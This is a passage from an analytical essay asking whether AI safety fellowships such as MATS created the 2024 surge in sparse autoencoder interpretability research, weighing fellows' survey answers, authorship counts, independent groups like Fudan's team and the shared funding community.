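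Two of these decisions could reasonably go the other way. Karvonen's paper came out while the summer programme was still running and had nine authors, so the work had probably started before he became a fellow. Someone who counts only work done inside the programme might drop it, which leaves two designs out of seven. The ReLU design could move in the opposite direction. Conjecture published it in a forum report, and the first formal paper to test it thoroughly on language models was the one by Cunningham and colleagues, whose first author was a MATS fellow. Starting from formal papers would raise the fellows' total, including joint work, from three to four. (SAEBench itself cites a 2024 Anthropic update for this design, because it tested Anthropic's version.)

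If a mentor's name also counts, the total rises to six out of seven, with only OpenAI's TopK left out. This figure is much less informative about MATS's output because it includes work that mentors did for their employers. Nanda and Conmy worked on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs as employees of Google DeepMind, and Sharkey worked on the original design at Conjecture. The larger figure does show how few people were involved, since one mentor, Nanda, is an author on four of the seven.

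Even the stricter result of three in seven is not an estimate of the fellows' share of SAE papers, partly because of who chose the seven designs. Five of them had at least one member of the SAEBench team among their original authors, and that team, whose benchmark was itself a MATS project, made the selection. I see no sign of bad faith, since all seven designs were well known, but a university team with no MATS connection might have chosen differently. SAEBench mentions other designs that it did not test, including Mudide's. Adding his, which was also joint work, as an eighth would bring the fellows' total to half.

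Each design also counts once, however many papers use it, and most SAE papers do not propose one. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues collected, 28 (20%) have dictionary design as their main topic. The rest test SAEs, explain what features mean, trace how a model reaches an answer or use SAEs for a practical task. Fellows could therefore have produced nearly half of the designs but a small fraction of the papers.

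The share is lower among the 43 works listed under *Sparse Coding*. Nanda is an author on 12 of them (28%), and adding papers by Conmy or Sharkey brings the total to 15 (35%), compared with five of the seven designs (71%). This list is also not a random sample, because people who follow AI safety compiled it and most of its entries postdate 2024. It has the same weakness as the mentor column, since some of Nanda's co-authors were fellows and others were not. Nobody has published the count needed for a proper share, which would check the first author of every SAE paper from 2023 and 2024, including forum posts, against the MATS alumni lists.

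### University papers in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it was stepping back from SAEs, but other researchers kept publishing papers on them. Publication delays explain only some of these papers, because those for ICLR 2026 were submitted about six months after the announcement. Lamsiyah and colleagues date 66 studies to 2026, already more than their total for all of 2025, even though their search ended before NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest AI conferences.

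The studies are not sorted by employer, so there is no exact figure for universities. Their topics show the method spreading beyond the group that started it. Studies of speech, images and other media rose from none in 2024 to 1 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Safety and alignment was the main topic of 2 studies in 2024, 6 in 2025 and 9 in 2026, which is between 11% and 14% of each year's total. Most of the others deal with questions that would be familiar to language researchers with no interest in AI risk. One project uses an SAE to remove signs of which language a text is in, so that a search engine can match documents by meaning across languages.

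University researchers were also writing surveys, which usually appear once a topic has more papers than a newcomer can read. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* appeared in 2025 and the Luxembourg survey a year later. Barez and colleagues, mostly from universities, still covered SAEs at length in their November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, with separate sections on variants, failure modes and successors such as transcoders. New work that autumn included *ClasSAE* (2026), a design that aligns features with known classes, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), a theoretical paper.

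Interest in the wider field also grew. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the NeurIPS 2025 workshop. Submissions more than doubled for the next workshop, seven months later, but a noticeable share looked like careless AI-generated text. Growth in the number of papers was therefore a weaker sign of growing research effort by 2026 than it had been in 2024.

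## What the fellows would have done without a fellowship

A fellow's SAE paper supports the creation claim only if the fellow would not have done the work without a fellowship. Nearly all the evidence comes from fellows' own answers when MATS asked what they would have done without the program. Their answers suggest that perhaps a quarter to a half of the winter cohort would have been doing alignment research anyway, though often alone and less productively.

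### What fellows told MATS

At the start of the winter programme, MATS asked each fellow to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Rocket and colleagues report answers to a similar question for Summer 2023.

| Alternative | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Research without a mentor | 50% (independent research) | 24% (independent alignment research) |
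| Research with a mentor | 13 fellows | 13% (8 fellows) |
| Independent study | 46% | no figure |
| A technology company | 41% | 21% (outside alignment) |
| Classes | no figure | 13% |

The three summer percentages add up to 137% because fellows could give several answers. The winter option also specified alignment research, while the summer figure may include research on other subjects. So the drop from 50% to 24% doesn't show that the winter fellows were less committed.

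It is less clear how many answers a winter fellow could give. MATS told fellows to pick the one category that fitted best, but wrote in its summary of the results that it allowed multiple responses. The response rate was high, because if eight people made up 13% of the answers, about 60 of the 63 fellows must have replied.

Most of the fellows who expected to have a mentor anyway were students, including seven of the eight in the winter and ten of the 13 in the summer. Doctoral students already have supervisors, so MATS could offer them a different mentor but was not their only source of mentorship.

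Fellows who would have done research anyway might have done it less well without MATS. One winter fellow expected to do similar work with less mentorship. A summer fellow would have had the same mentor, but only remotely, and doubted that anything would have come of it. When Rocket and colleagues asked summer fellows to compare their summer with the one they would have had without MATS, nine said they would have spent the time "somewhat less usefully" and eight said "much less usefully". Only 17 people answered this optional question, and those who thought MATS had wasted their summer may have skipped it.

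Some fellows were probably too optimistic about what they would have done without a fellowship. One winter fellow named a job as a research engineer at an AI laboratory, then added that this might not have been realistic. Later evidence supports this doubt. When MATS followed up the winter fellows who had stayed for the extension phase, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI laboratory and then did so. Independent research was easier to get into. Six of the 18 people who answered the follow-up were doing it five months after the extension, although having been through MATS gave them an advantage.

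The question also covered only the absence of MATS, with every other fellowship still available. One winter fellow would have gone to Astra, or to a PhD if Astra had not existed either. The creation claim is about fellowships in general, so this person should count as someone who might have needed one. Some of the fellows who expected to do mentored research may have been in the same position.

### An estimate for the winter cohort

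These answers allow a rough estimate of how many people the winter programme added to mechanistic interpretability. If 37% of the 63 fellows worked on it, that is about 23 people. Between 24% and 37% of the cohort would have done alignment research without MATS. The lower figure is right if everyone who named research with a mentor also named research without one, and the higher figure is right if nobody named both. (It is a coincidence that 37% appears twice.)

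Applying those rates to the 23 fellows gives

23 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 14 and 23 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 17

MATS would therefore have added about 14 to 17 people for one ten-week term, or roughly three person-years of work. The result depends on four assumptions:

- Mechanistic interpretability had the same share of fellows as it had of symposium talks.
- Fellows in that area had the same alternatives as the rest of the cohort.
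- Fellows who did not name independent alignment research would have done no alignment research at all.
- Fellows guessed correctly.

The second assumption is doubtful. Neel Nanda's ten fellows had already worked on an interpretability problem to apply, so they were probably more likely than most to have continued without a fellowship.

The third is doubtful too. At least 29% of the winter fellows named none of the four alternatives in the table, and some of them may have had an alignment internship or another fellowship in mind. If half of that 29% would have done alignment research, the share who would have done it without MATS rises from 37% to about 52%, and the number added falls to 11.

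The estimate also covers all of mechanistic interpretability, and not all 23 people worked on SAEs. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 did. At the same rates, eight or nine would not otherwise have been doing alignment research that winter. That is few people, but the programme was also small, and a single fellow could matter a great deal, as Joseph Bloom did.

### Publications and the people who answered

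In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts. It reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

This is the most direct evidence that MATS affected what its fellows produced, but the 78% cannot be a share of all 72 respondents, because only 68% of them had published any alignment research. If it is a share of those who had published, it represents about 38 people. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total, so those 38 are roughly a quarter of all alumni. The true share could be higher, because some of the 85 or so who didn't respond might have given the same answer.

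The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the best-known SAE work first appeared there, so this is less of a weakness for SAE research than it might seem.

MATS also combined the answers "possibly" and "probably", although someone who thinks there was only a one-in-five chance of never writing the paper could choose "possibly". The 78% could therefore consist mostly of people who were fairly sure that MATS had been necessary or mostly of people who could not rule it out.

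The survey also covers the wrong period for measuring the surge. Its four cohorts ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023, before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Some respondents may have done early SAE work, but the survey leaves out fellows who joined in 2024.

Gratitude could have biased the alumni survey more than the winter one, making MATS look more necessary than it was. The alumni were judging a programme that had housed them, introduced them to collaborators and in some cases launched their careers, while the winter fellows answered at the start, before they had received most of those benefits. But the winter fellows had a reason to make MATS look less necessary, because mentors and MATS staff would later decide who could stay for the extension, and saying that they would be doing alignment research regardless was a good way to look committed.

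In the alumni survey, 30 per cent also said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many fellows were already strongly motivated. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. MATS may therefore be selecting people who would have succeeded without it and crediting the programme with their success.

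Willingness to forgo the stipend is weaker evidence than that, because the offer still included a mentor, housing, food and an office. When MATS asked some alumni why they would have accepted so little, several mentioned those benefits, and others had savings or a job to return to. They were describing what they would give up to attend MATS, not whether they could do the research without it.

MATS also affects timing. In the alumni survey, 10% said that the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, wrote that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have got there anyway. Timing matters to the creation claim because the surge lasted little more than a year. Someone who would otherwise have taken up SAEs in 2025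 adds as much to the 2024 total as someone who would never have done so.

### Applicants whom nobody followed up

Comparing fellows with similar people who did not get in would improve on the fellows' own guesses. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, checked 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR and Astra, and found that none had published such a comparison. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes. MATS was among the more open of the 17, so the evidence about SAE researchers who came through the other programmes is even more limited.

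She suggests comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. Differences between such close scores are largely noise, so the two groups should be about equally able, and any later difference between them would be mostly due to the programme. Her main outcome is whether someone works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. For the SAE surge, it could be whether the person had published anything on SAEs by then. Both outcomes can be checked from public sources, without a survey.

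Nanda's winter stream would be a good place to try this. The 20 eligible trainees he turned down had received the same teaching on SAEs as the ten he chose, so comparing the two groups would measure the effect of the ten weeks in Berkeley rather than the training.

The numbers are too small for a firm answer, though. Suppose five of the ten who advanced later published on SAEs (50%), compared with five of the 20 who did not advance (25%). Even if admission had no effect and ten of the 30 were going to publish anyway, five or more of them would end up in the admitted group by chance about one time in six. The ten were also probably stronger to begin with, since they had done best in the sprint. Combining several programmes would give a larger sample, and studying only the closest admission decisions would reduce the difference in initial strength.

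Even a good study of this kind would be most informative about borderline applicants. Commenters on Thomas-Walters's post pointed out that a few exceptional people may account for much of a programme's impact, and that they are rarely near the cut-off. She replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

The 14 people who attended Nanda's training with no chance of advancing still came to lectures and reading groups. MATS also let them do the two-week research sprint, but as far as it knew, none of them completed it. This may suggest that interest in the subject wasn't enough to get them through the sprint without the prospect of a place. But they may have had less free time than the other trainees, so it doesn't show what Nanda's fellows would have done.

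More recent alumni figures do not fill the gap. In a recruitment post for Summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, but did not explain how it calculated this. Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, found a similar 80% using the public profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He calls the result directional because he worked quickly, extracted the data with AI tools and used his own judgment about who counted as working in AI safety. He could also include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. Those who had left the field may have been less likely to mention it.

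Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it covers only people who were admitted. If 70% of comparable rejected applicants also ended up in AI safety, the fellowship would have raised the rate by ten percentage points. If only 20% did, the increase would have been 60 points. Kidd says MATS is working on an updated analysis of its impact and that Coefficient Giving, its main funder, has done its own detailed investigations, but the funder has not published them.

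### New researchers and changes of topic

A fellowship can increase the number of people working on SAEs by bringing someone into research or by giving an existing researcher a new topic. Suppose three fellows each write an SAE paper. Without MATS, one would have written software for a bank, another would have studied deception in language models on a grant, and the third would have trained SAEs at home. MATS adds the software engineer to AI safety research. It moves the deception researcher from one safety topic to another, so SAE research gains a person whom deception research loses. For the fellow who would have trained SAEs anyway, MATS changes only the working conditions.

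Both the engineer and the deception researcher can count toward the creation claim, since neither would have worked on SAEs otherwise. The estimate of 14 to 17 people includes only fellows like the engineer. The other six to nine of the 23 would have been doing alignment research anyway, but MATS did not report what they would have studied. Some might have worked on SAEs without a fellowship, while others may have changed topic because of a mentor, the training or the people around them.

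Both kinds of change appear in the comments MATS collected from alumni. One person said they would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and was unsure whether that was a good thing. Another said they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations, a theoretical area of alignment research.

Adam Karvonen had done interpretability research before he joined Nanda's stream, so he looks more like a researcher who changed topic than a new researcher, though MATS may not be why he moved to SAEs.

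Clay found that 33 of the 218 MATS alumni in his data, or 15%, had done another fellowship first. MATS did not bring these people into AI safety, but an earlier programme may have. The true share is probably higher, because people are less likely to list a junior programme on LinkedIn. The other 85% had no earlier fellowship in his data, but some may already have been studying alignment at a university or on their own.

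Mentors may have mattered most to people already connected to the field. Rocket and colleagues found that summer fellows who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organisation attributed more of MATS's value to their mentor, even after allowing for how highly they rated that mentor. Rocket and colleagues suggest these fellows had less to gain from meeting people in the Berkeley research community. The result comes from one cohort of 60 and covers every research area. But it fits the idea that, for people already on their way into AI safety, a fellowship could mainly change their work, including its topic.

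## Whether the field would have taken up sparse autoencoders anyway

Some fellows would never have studied SAEs without a fellowship, but a doctoral student or a new employee at a laboratory might have written a similar paper a few months later. Fellows' answers about their own plans can't show whether that would have happened, so other groups' work on the same idea is better evidence.

People in the field disagree about whether the surge would have happened without the fellowships. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga comes close to saying that the fellowships created it, crediting much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's "charisma and sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". The username apparently belongs to Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the MATS mentor who used SAEs to study planning, so he knew many of the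 people involved. But his remark is an impression, since he writes that he did not follow the excitement at its peak in 2024, and he places Cunningham and colleagues at Conjecture, which was not one of their affiliations.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from four American universities, gives a history closer to the path claim. It begins with Anthropic's work on small models in late 2023 and continues through OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Fudan University in Shanghai, with Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 as a step on the way to larger models. It has its own mistake, crediting Anthropic with the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. University researchers who learned the history this way would naturally think of SAEs as Anthropic's idea.

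### What each claim requires

The claim that fellowships created the surge holds only if fellows and the people they taught or equipped did a large part of the work, most of them had no other route to it, and nobody else was ready to replace them. The evidence on designs and on fellows' alternatives partly supports the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge, because people who would have replaced the fellows may have stayed away when they saw fellows already working on the problem.

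For the field to have taken up sparse autoencoders without the fellowships, the idea must have been public and attractive enough to spread by October 2023. Enough people must also have had the time, money and computing power to pursue it without a fellowship, and their work must not have depended on things that fellows made.

A middle position is that laboratories and universities would have taken up SAEs anyway, but the fellowships made the surge earlier or larger, or changed the kind of research it produced. Without the fellowships, for example, there might have been as many giant dictionaries but fewer tests of whether small ones were any good.

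| | When groups without fellows start | What happens when mentors move on | How other MATS topics fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation claim | Late, or only with fellows' tools | SAE work shrinks | Topics with similar support grow too |
| Path claim | Within months of Anthropic's paper | Work continues wherever the method is useful | Growth depends on the method |
| Middle position | Soon, but on fewer or different problems | Work continues, perhaps more slowly | Growth is greatest where a promising method meets many fellows |

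The claims overlap more than the table suggests, because a delay can look like either one. As an invented example, suppose the field publishes 4, 12, 30 and 34 SAE papers in the four half-years of 2024 and 2025, and that without fellowships everything would have happened six months later, giving 0, 4, 12 and 30. The total for 2024 would fall from 16 to 4, so there would be no comparable surge that year and the creation claim would look right. In the second half of 2025, the field would publish 30 papers instead of 34, and the path claim would look right. A conclusion about 2024 therefore may not hold for later years.

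### The first months after Anthropic's paper

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan, is the best example of an early group outside the fellowships. By February 2024, the team had trained dictionaries on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello (He, Ge et al., 2024, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They wanted to know how features in one layer produce features in the next. The usual method is to change one activation at a time and rerun part of the model, which is slow with thousands of features.

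The Fudan team avoided this by training a dictionary on the output of every attention and MLP layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a later layer is a sum of earlier features, each multiplied by its strength. Suppose the input is 2**a** + 3**b**, where **a** and **b** are earlier features, and a later feature has encoder row **w**. If **w** · **a** = 0.5 and **w** · **b** = −0.1, then **a** contributes 1.0 and **b** contributes −0.3, for a total of 0.7 before any offset. This calculation works for attention layers if the attention pattern is treated as fixed, but MLP layers need an approximation. In one game, the team traced a feature for a newly flipped piece back to three features for consecutive moves along a line.

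He and colleagues thank the Cunningham and Bricken teams for publishing their training procedures and experimental details. They also relied on Nanda's earlier Othello code and on TransformerLens, his software library for looking inside transformers. Fudan supplied the computing power, and the acknowledgements name no AI safety funder. The group therefore learned the method from published work, some of it by people connected to MATS, without needing a place on a programme.

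The Fudan group had the same idea at about the same time as two MATS fellows, Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, who had used Nanda's training sprint to apply SAEs to attention-layer outputs. The Fudan paper cites the fellows' report as concurrent work. If the pair had never joined MATS, another group would still have tried SAEs on attention layers that winter. The Fudan model was much smaller and was trained only on Othello, so the two projects were not interchangeable.

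About 75% of the entries in each of the Fudan team's dictionaries never activated, which the team blamed on a sparsity penalty that may have been too weak. Colleagues in a MATS office might have helped with this problem. Bloom faced similar practical problems that winter and could ask other fellows and Anthropic's researchers for advice. One comparison can't establish that fellowships gave a general advantage, but it is consistent with the middle position that outsiders could start without them but might progress more slowly.

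By October 2024, the same university had produced infrastructure on a much larger scale. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, covering every layer and its parts, with about 32,000 or 128,000 entries in each dictionary. The team adapted OpenAI's TopK design and published its own training and visualisation software. Like Bloom, it hoped to spare other researchers from training the same dictionaries again, but it did not need his code.

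University researchers elsewhere were also working on SAEs by the spring. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reviews a paper by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues that used SAE features to trace how a small Pythia model handles several language tasks. Rager joined Nanda's MATS stream that summer. A list of alumni papers could make his SAE research look like a product of MATS, although he began working on SAEs before the programme.

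OpenAI's work also supports the path claim. In June 2024 it published its 16-million-entry dictionary in a paper that Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Arthur Conmy did not co-author. A project of that size must have begun well before the paper came out, and there is no reason to think OpenAI was waiting for fellows' results.

These examples make it very likely that some SAE research would have followed Anthropic's paper without fellowships, but they are weaker evidence of how much. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. In a field that small, the roughly 23 MATS fellows who may have worked on the subject that winter were a large addition, even for ten weeks. Without them, a few independent groups could have kept working on the method but produced much less of the smaller, exploratory work.

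### After the programme and its mentors changed course

MATS's plan to reduce its share of mechanistic interpretability is a poor test of whether the fellowships sustained the surge in SAE work, because the number of fellows in the area probably never fell. MATS put interpretability of all kinds at 44% of fellows' research in the winter and aimed for 35% in Summer 2024. But it supported about 90 fellows that summer, up from 63, so meeting the target exactly would have raised the number in interpretability from about 28 to about 32.

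Google DeepMind's change of direction is a better test. In its first progress update, the company's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It had found that SAEs did worse than simple linear classifiers at recognising harmful requests under unfamiliar conditions, and several other groups had also reported disappointing results. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour and was open to resuming the research if there was progress on the method's main problems.

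The other two mentors most closely associated with the surge also shifted their attention away from SAEs. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs and turned to taking apart a model's weights instead of its activations. Conmy, who had told earlier applicants that he worked with SAEs a lot, later moved to Anthropic. MATS's page *Arthur Conmy* lists three areas he finds promising, none of which is SAE research.

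SAE papers nevertheless kept increasing through 2025 and into 2026. The published counts concentrate on language processing, so they probably miss much of the work in biology. *InterPLM* (2024), for example, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. The SAEs expanded each layer's 320 numbers into 10,420 entries, which matched many more known biological concepts than individual neurons did. Some entries pointed to annotations missing from protein databases. Changing an entry's strength also affected the model's predictions at other places in the protein.

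The biologists continued their work after Google DeepMind's team had moved on. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 entries, trained on a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Only 64 entries are active for each amino acid, under the TopK rule that OpenAI had applied to GPT-4. GPT-5 wrote descriptions of all the entries, a more elaborate form of the automated labelling in the 2023 papers. The laboratories' published methods clearly influenced this work, while any influence from a fellowship would be indirect.

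The two protein papers are evidence that the method had become useful to people with goals other than AI safety. A biologist who wants to predict what an enzyme does has a reason to use it without an AI safety mentor's influence. The papers are not evidence that this work started independently, because *InterPLM* came out 14 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

The persistence of SAE research counts strongly against the version of the creation claim in which the research existed only because fellowships kept supplying people. It counts much less against the claim about 2024, because a new method may need a concentrated group of enthusiasts to get started and then do well without them. Fellows' code and benchmarks also stayed available after the fellows had moved on.

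### Other topics that MATS supported

MATS supported several other lines of research at the same time, and if a place on the programme had been enough to create a surge, those topics should have had one too. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) lists Alex Turner, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Vanessa Kosoy among the winter mentors. Turner was known for activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Hoogland and Murfet worked on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Kosoy worked on agent foundations.

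How well each topic suited a beginner with ten weeks can explain much of the difference. SAEs were highly visible and took little compute to train, and newcomers could start from Nanda's tutorial and dictionaries. The work was also easy to divide. A 12-layer model has 36 dictionaries to train, one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer, and researchers can train a new set for each change of model or SAE design.

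Agent foundations has far fewer small experiments of this kind. A newcomer usually has to learn the mathematics and then make progress on a problem that experienced researchers have not solved. Developmental interpretability has experiments, but they require difficult theory and copies of a model saved at many points in its training. These differences seriously weaken the creation claim, because they would have made SAEs attractive to students and independent researchers as well as to fellows.

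In activation engineering, a researcher runs a model on two contrasting words, such as "love" and "hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. This requires no training, so it can be cheaper than an SAE. If low cost had been the main reason for the SAE surge, activation engineering should have spread at least as easily.

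Activation engineering did grow to some extent. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, cites Turner's work along with later studies that find and use meaningful directions in activations. One of these, led by Andy Arditi, a fellow in Nanda's stream, found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. In late 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on a case at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complicated methods. Nobody has counted papers on activation engineering by the same rule as SAE papers, so it would be wrong to say that only SAE research grew.

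SAEs did have one practical advantage over steering, which is that one trained SAE can lead to many more projects than one steering vector. A steering vector usually serves one purpose, while an SAE's dictionary holds thousands of entries that other people can browse, label, test and criticise.

Job prospects also drew newcomers to the topic. Commenting on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a reader noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the three most popular employers among fellows. Someone replied on MATS's behalf that most fellows were working on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. The reader then suggested that some fellows might also have chosen their subject because they wanted to work at a laboratory. All three companies published large SAE projects that year, and Anthropic was hiring. On this account, as in the path claim, the laboratories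 created much of the demand and the fellowships helped people meet it.

The comparison is far from even, however. Agent foundations made up 8% of fellows' research that winter, or about five people, while Nanda's stream alone had ten. MATS's *Winter 2024* summarises the cohort's research areas without mentioning agent foundations or developmental interpretability. A fair test would need topics with similar numbers of fellows. The result is also consistent with the claim that fellowships created the surge, because they could have been necessary without being sufficient. The comparison does rule out the idea that MATS could have produced a surge in any subject it chose.

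The path claim is harder to defend in a comparison over time. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven studies of sparse representations by the older community of language researchers, published between 2018 and 2023. Yun and colleagues had learned a dictionary from a transformer in 2021. The basic mathematics was public and took few resources to use throughout those years, yet there was no surge. Anthropic's 2023 results were more striking than the earlier ones and had a clear purpose. But by then the fellowships had also helped to assemble a group of newcomers who were looking for this kind of problem.

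### How independent the outside groups were

The path claim relies heavily on what laboratories and universities did, so it matters whether these groups were really separate from the fellowships. Many had at least one person in common. Saphra and Wiegreffe name 11 works as part of the "flurry of followup work" that Anthropic's SAE results inspired. At least seven have a MATS mentor, fellow or former fellow among their authors:

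- three papers from Google DeepMind, with Nanda and Conmy
- *Scaling Monosemanticity* from Anthropic, with Hoagy Cunningham
- a paper from Apollo Research, with Sharkey and the fellow Jordan Taylor
- Adam Karvonen's paper on board games
- the attention-layer work by Kissane and Krzyzanowski

Only the last two had fellows as lead authors, and Karvonen's project probably began before he joined MATS. Most of the connections came from people who split their time between a lab and MATS, or who had moved from one to the other.

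Of the six works on vision or image generation listed under *Sparse Coding*, four have Nanda, Conmy or Sharkey as an author, so work on images can't be assumed to be independent. The other two, one led by Mateusz Pach and one by Isabel Papadimitriou, are better candidates for research that started elsewhere. People interested in AI safety compiled the list, so it probably over-represents researchers they already knew.

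University affiliations can hide the same connections. Nanda mentions Josh Engels as a MATS participant who had already written several good interpretability papers. Engels also co-wrote papers on SAEs with Max Tegmark of MIT. A count by institution would assign those papers to a university and a count by alumni would assign them to MATS, and neither is obviously wrong.

The fellowships and the laboratories shared staff, but the fellowships more plausibly affected whom the laboratories hired than whether they worked on SAEs. Anthropic had chosen the method before Cunningham joined, and Nanda would still have led a team at Google DeepMind if MATS had not existed. According to the reply on MATS's behalf in the discussion of the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, senior researchers can observe fellows for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire them. Without such a long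 trial, a laboratory might have hired other people, or the same people later. It could still have pursued SAEs, though perhaps with less experienced staff.

The tools fellows built are a stronger reason to doubt the path claim. A student who learned from Callum McDougall's exercises, downloaded Bloom's dictionaries and trained more with SAELens could be counted in the statistics as an outsider while depending on philanthropic funding at every step. Without the fellowships, the field would have lost some of that help as well as the fellows' own papers.

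But researchers had other sources of help. The Fudan team wrote its own software, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. In April 2024, Anthropic published a detailed recipe for training SAEs, including the learning rate, batch size and schedule for increasing the sparsity penalty, and explained which of its earlier techniques it had dropped. A capable engineer could have started from these materials. Fellows' tools probably mattered most to people with less experience and little computing power, who might otherwise have chosen an easier topic.

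### One community with shared money and forums

The fellowships and Anthropic's paper may also have a common cause. Both came out of a small community whose members read the same forums, applied to the same funders and often knew one another. If that community was already becoming interested in superposition, its mentors, laboratories and newcomers could all have turned to SAEs at about the same time. The fellowships and the surge would then have grown together even if neither did much to cause the other.

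Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this community formed. Language researchers had been publishing studies of what neural networks learn since at least 2016, and in 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a popular workshop on the subject. Mechanistic interpretability began separately. Chris Olah coined the term for his research on image models in 2020, and he and his colleagues turned to language models the following year. By then, the two groups had similar methods and goals, and the main difference between them was cultural. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed AI threatened human survival.

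Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and many academics did not know about it. Conjecture's SAE report was itself a forum post, so its most likely readers were people who already followed AI safety. This helps explain why early SAE researchers were so closely connected, and why language researchers with years of experience in sparse coding were not among the first to join them.

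*Mechanistic?* also identifies MATS as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning, and notes that charities in the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars for this research. (Effective altruism tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its donors support AI safety.) Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this money and attention led established academics to call their own work mechanistic, writing that "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Philanthropy could therefore have contributed to the later growth of SAE research at universities, even where no fellow was involved.

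The evidence for that last step is thin. *Unboxing the Black Box* gives a similar account of the conflict between the two communities, including complaints that newcomers were rediscovering known methods, but says academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". If so, the social pressure was weaker than Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest. They belong to the older community, although they discussed their article with Nanda and Olah. They also sorted papers into camps partly by their authors' networks. Their history makes a common cause plausible but does not measure how much of the surge it explains. That cause is also unlikely to explain the protein research.

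An author list shows more concretely how small the community was. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 paper separate from Nanda's list of problems, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, Harvard, MIT and MATS, among others. Five of them had mentored in the Winter 2023–24 programme: Nanda, Sharkey, Garriga-Alonso, Stephen Casper and Jessica Rumbelow. Treating each institution's view of SAEs as independent evidence of their value would therefore count some of the same conversations several times.

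The common-cause explanation also fits who left SAE research and who stayed. Nanda's team, Sharkey's group and Conmy all changed direction, while researchers with weaker ties to AI safety continued. In October 2024, five months before Google DeepMind's announcement, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the alignment community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that some researchers and money would leave while others carried on. So far this has happened only to SAEs. Funders have not abandoned interpretability as a whole, and Nanda's team still works on it.

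Whether the field would have taken up sparse autoencoders without fellowships depends partly on whether the philanthropic money that supported both the fellowships and individual researchers would also have been missing. If only the programmes disappear, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy could still have paid promising people directly, as they did for Logan Smith and Robert Huben before October 2023. Nanda could have supervised some of them informally, though probably far fewer than he did through MATS. If the money disappears too, the early work seems much less likely to have happened, because three of the September 2023 paper's five authors had such support.

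## Whether concentrating on sparse autoencoders was a good use of fellows

The surge took up the time of people who could have worked on something else. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on what mentors and fellows could reasonably expect from SAEs in late 2023, and partly on how useful the method turned out to be. The choice could have been reasonable even if the results were disappointing. The tests that led many researchers to doubt SAEs appeared in early 2025, about a year after the winter fellows had started their projects.

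### What the bet looked like in late 2023

The two 2023 papers gave good evidence that SAE features were easier to understand than neurons, and the experiments were cheap. If the method kept improving, researchers might one day list everything a model represents and check the list for signs of deception. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks many people were excited about SAEs as a step towards this goal, known as enumerative safety. Even a modest chance of reaching it justified a fair number of ten-week projects.

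There were also reasons for caution. Reconstructions lost information that the model needed, and many dictionary entries never activated. Neither paper showed that an SAE could do a practical task better than a simpler tool.

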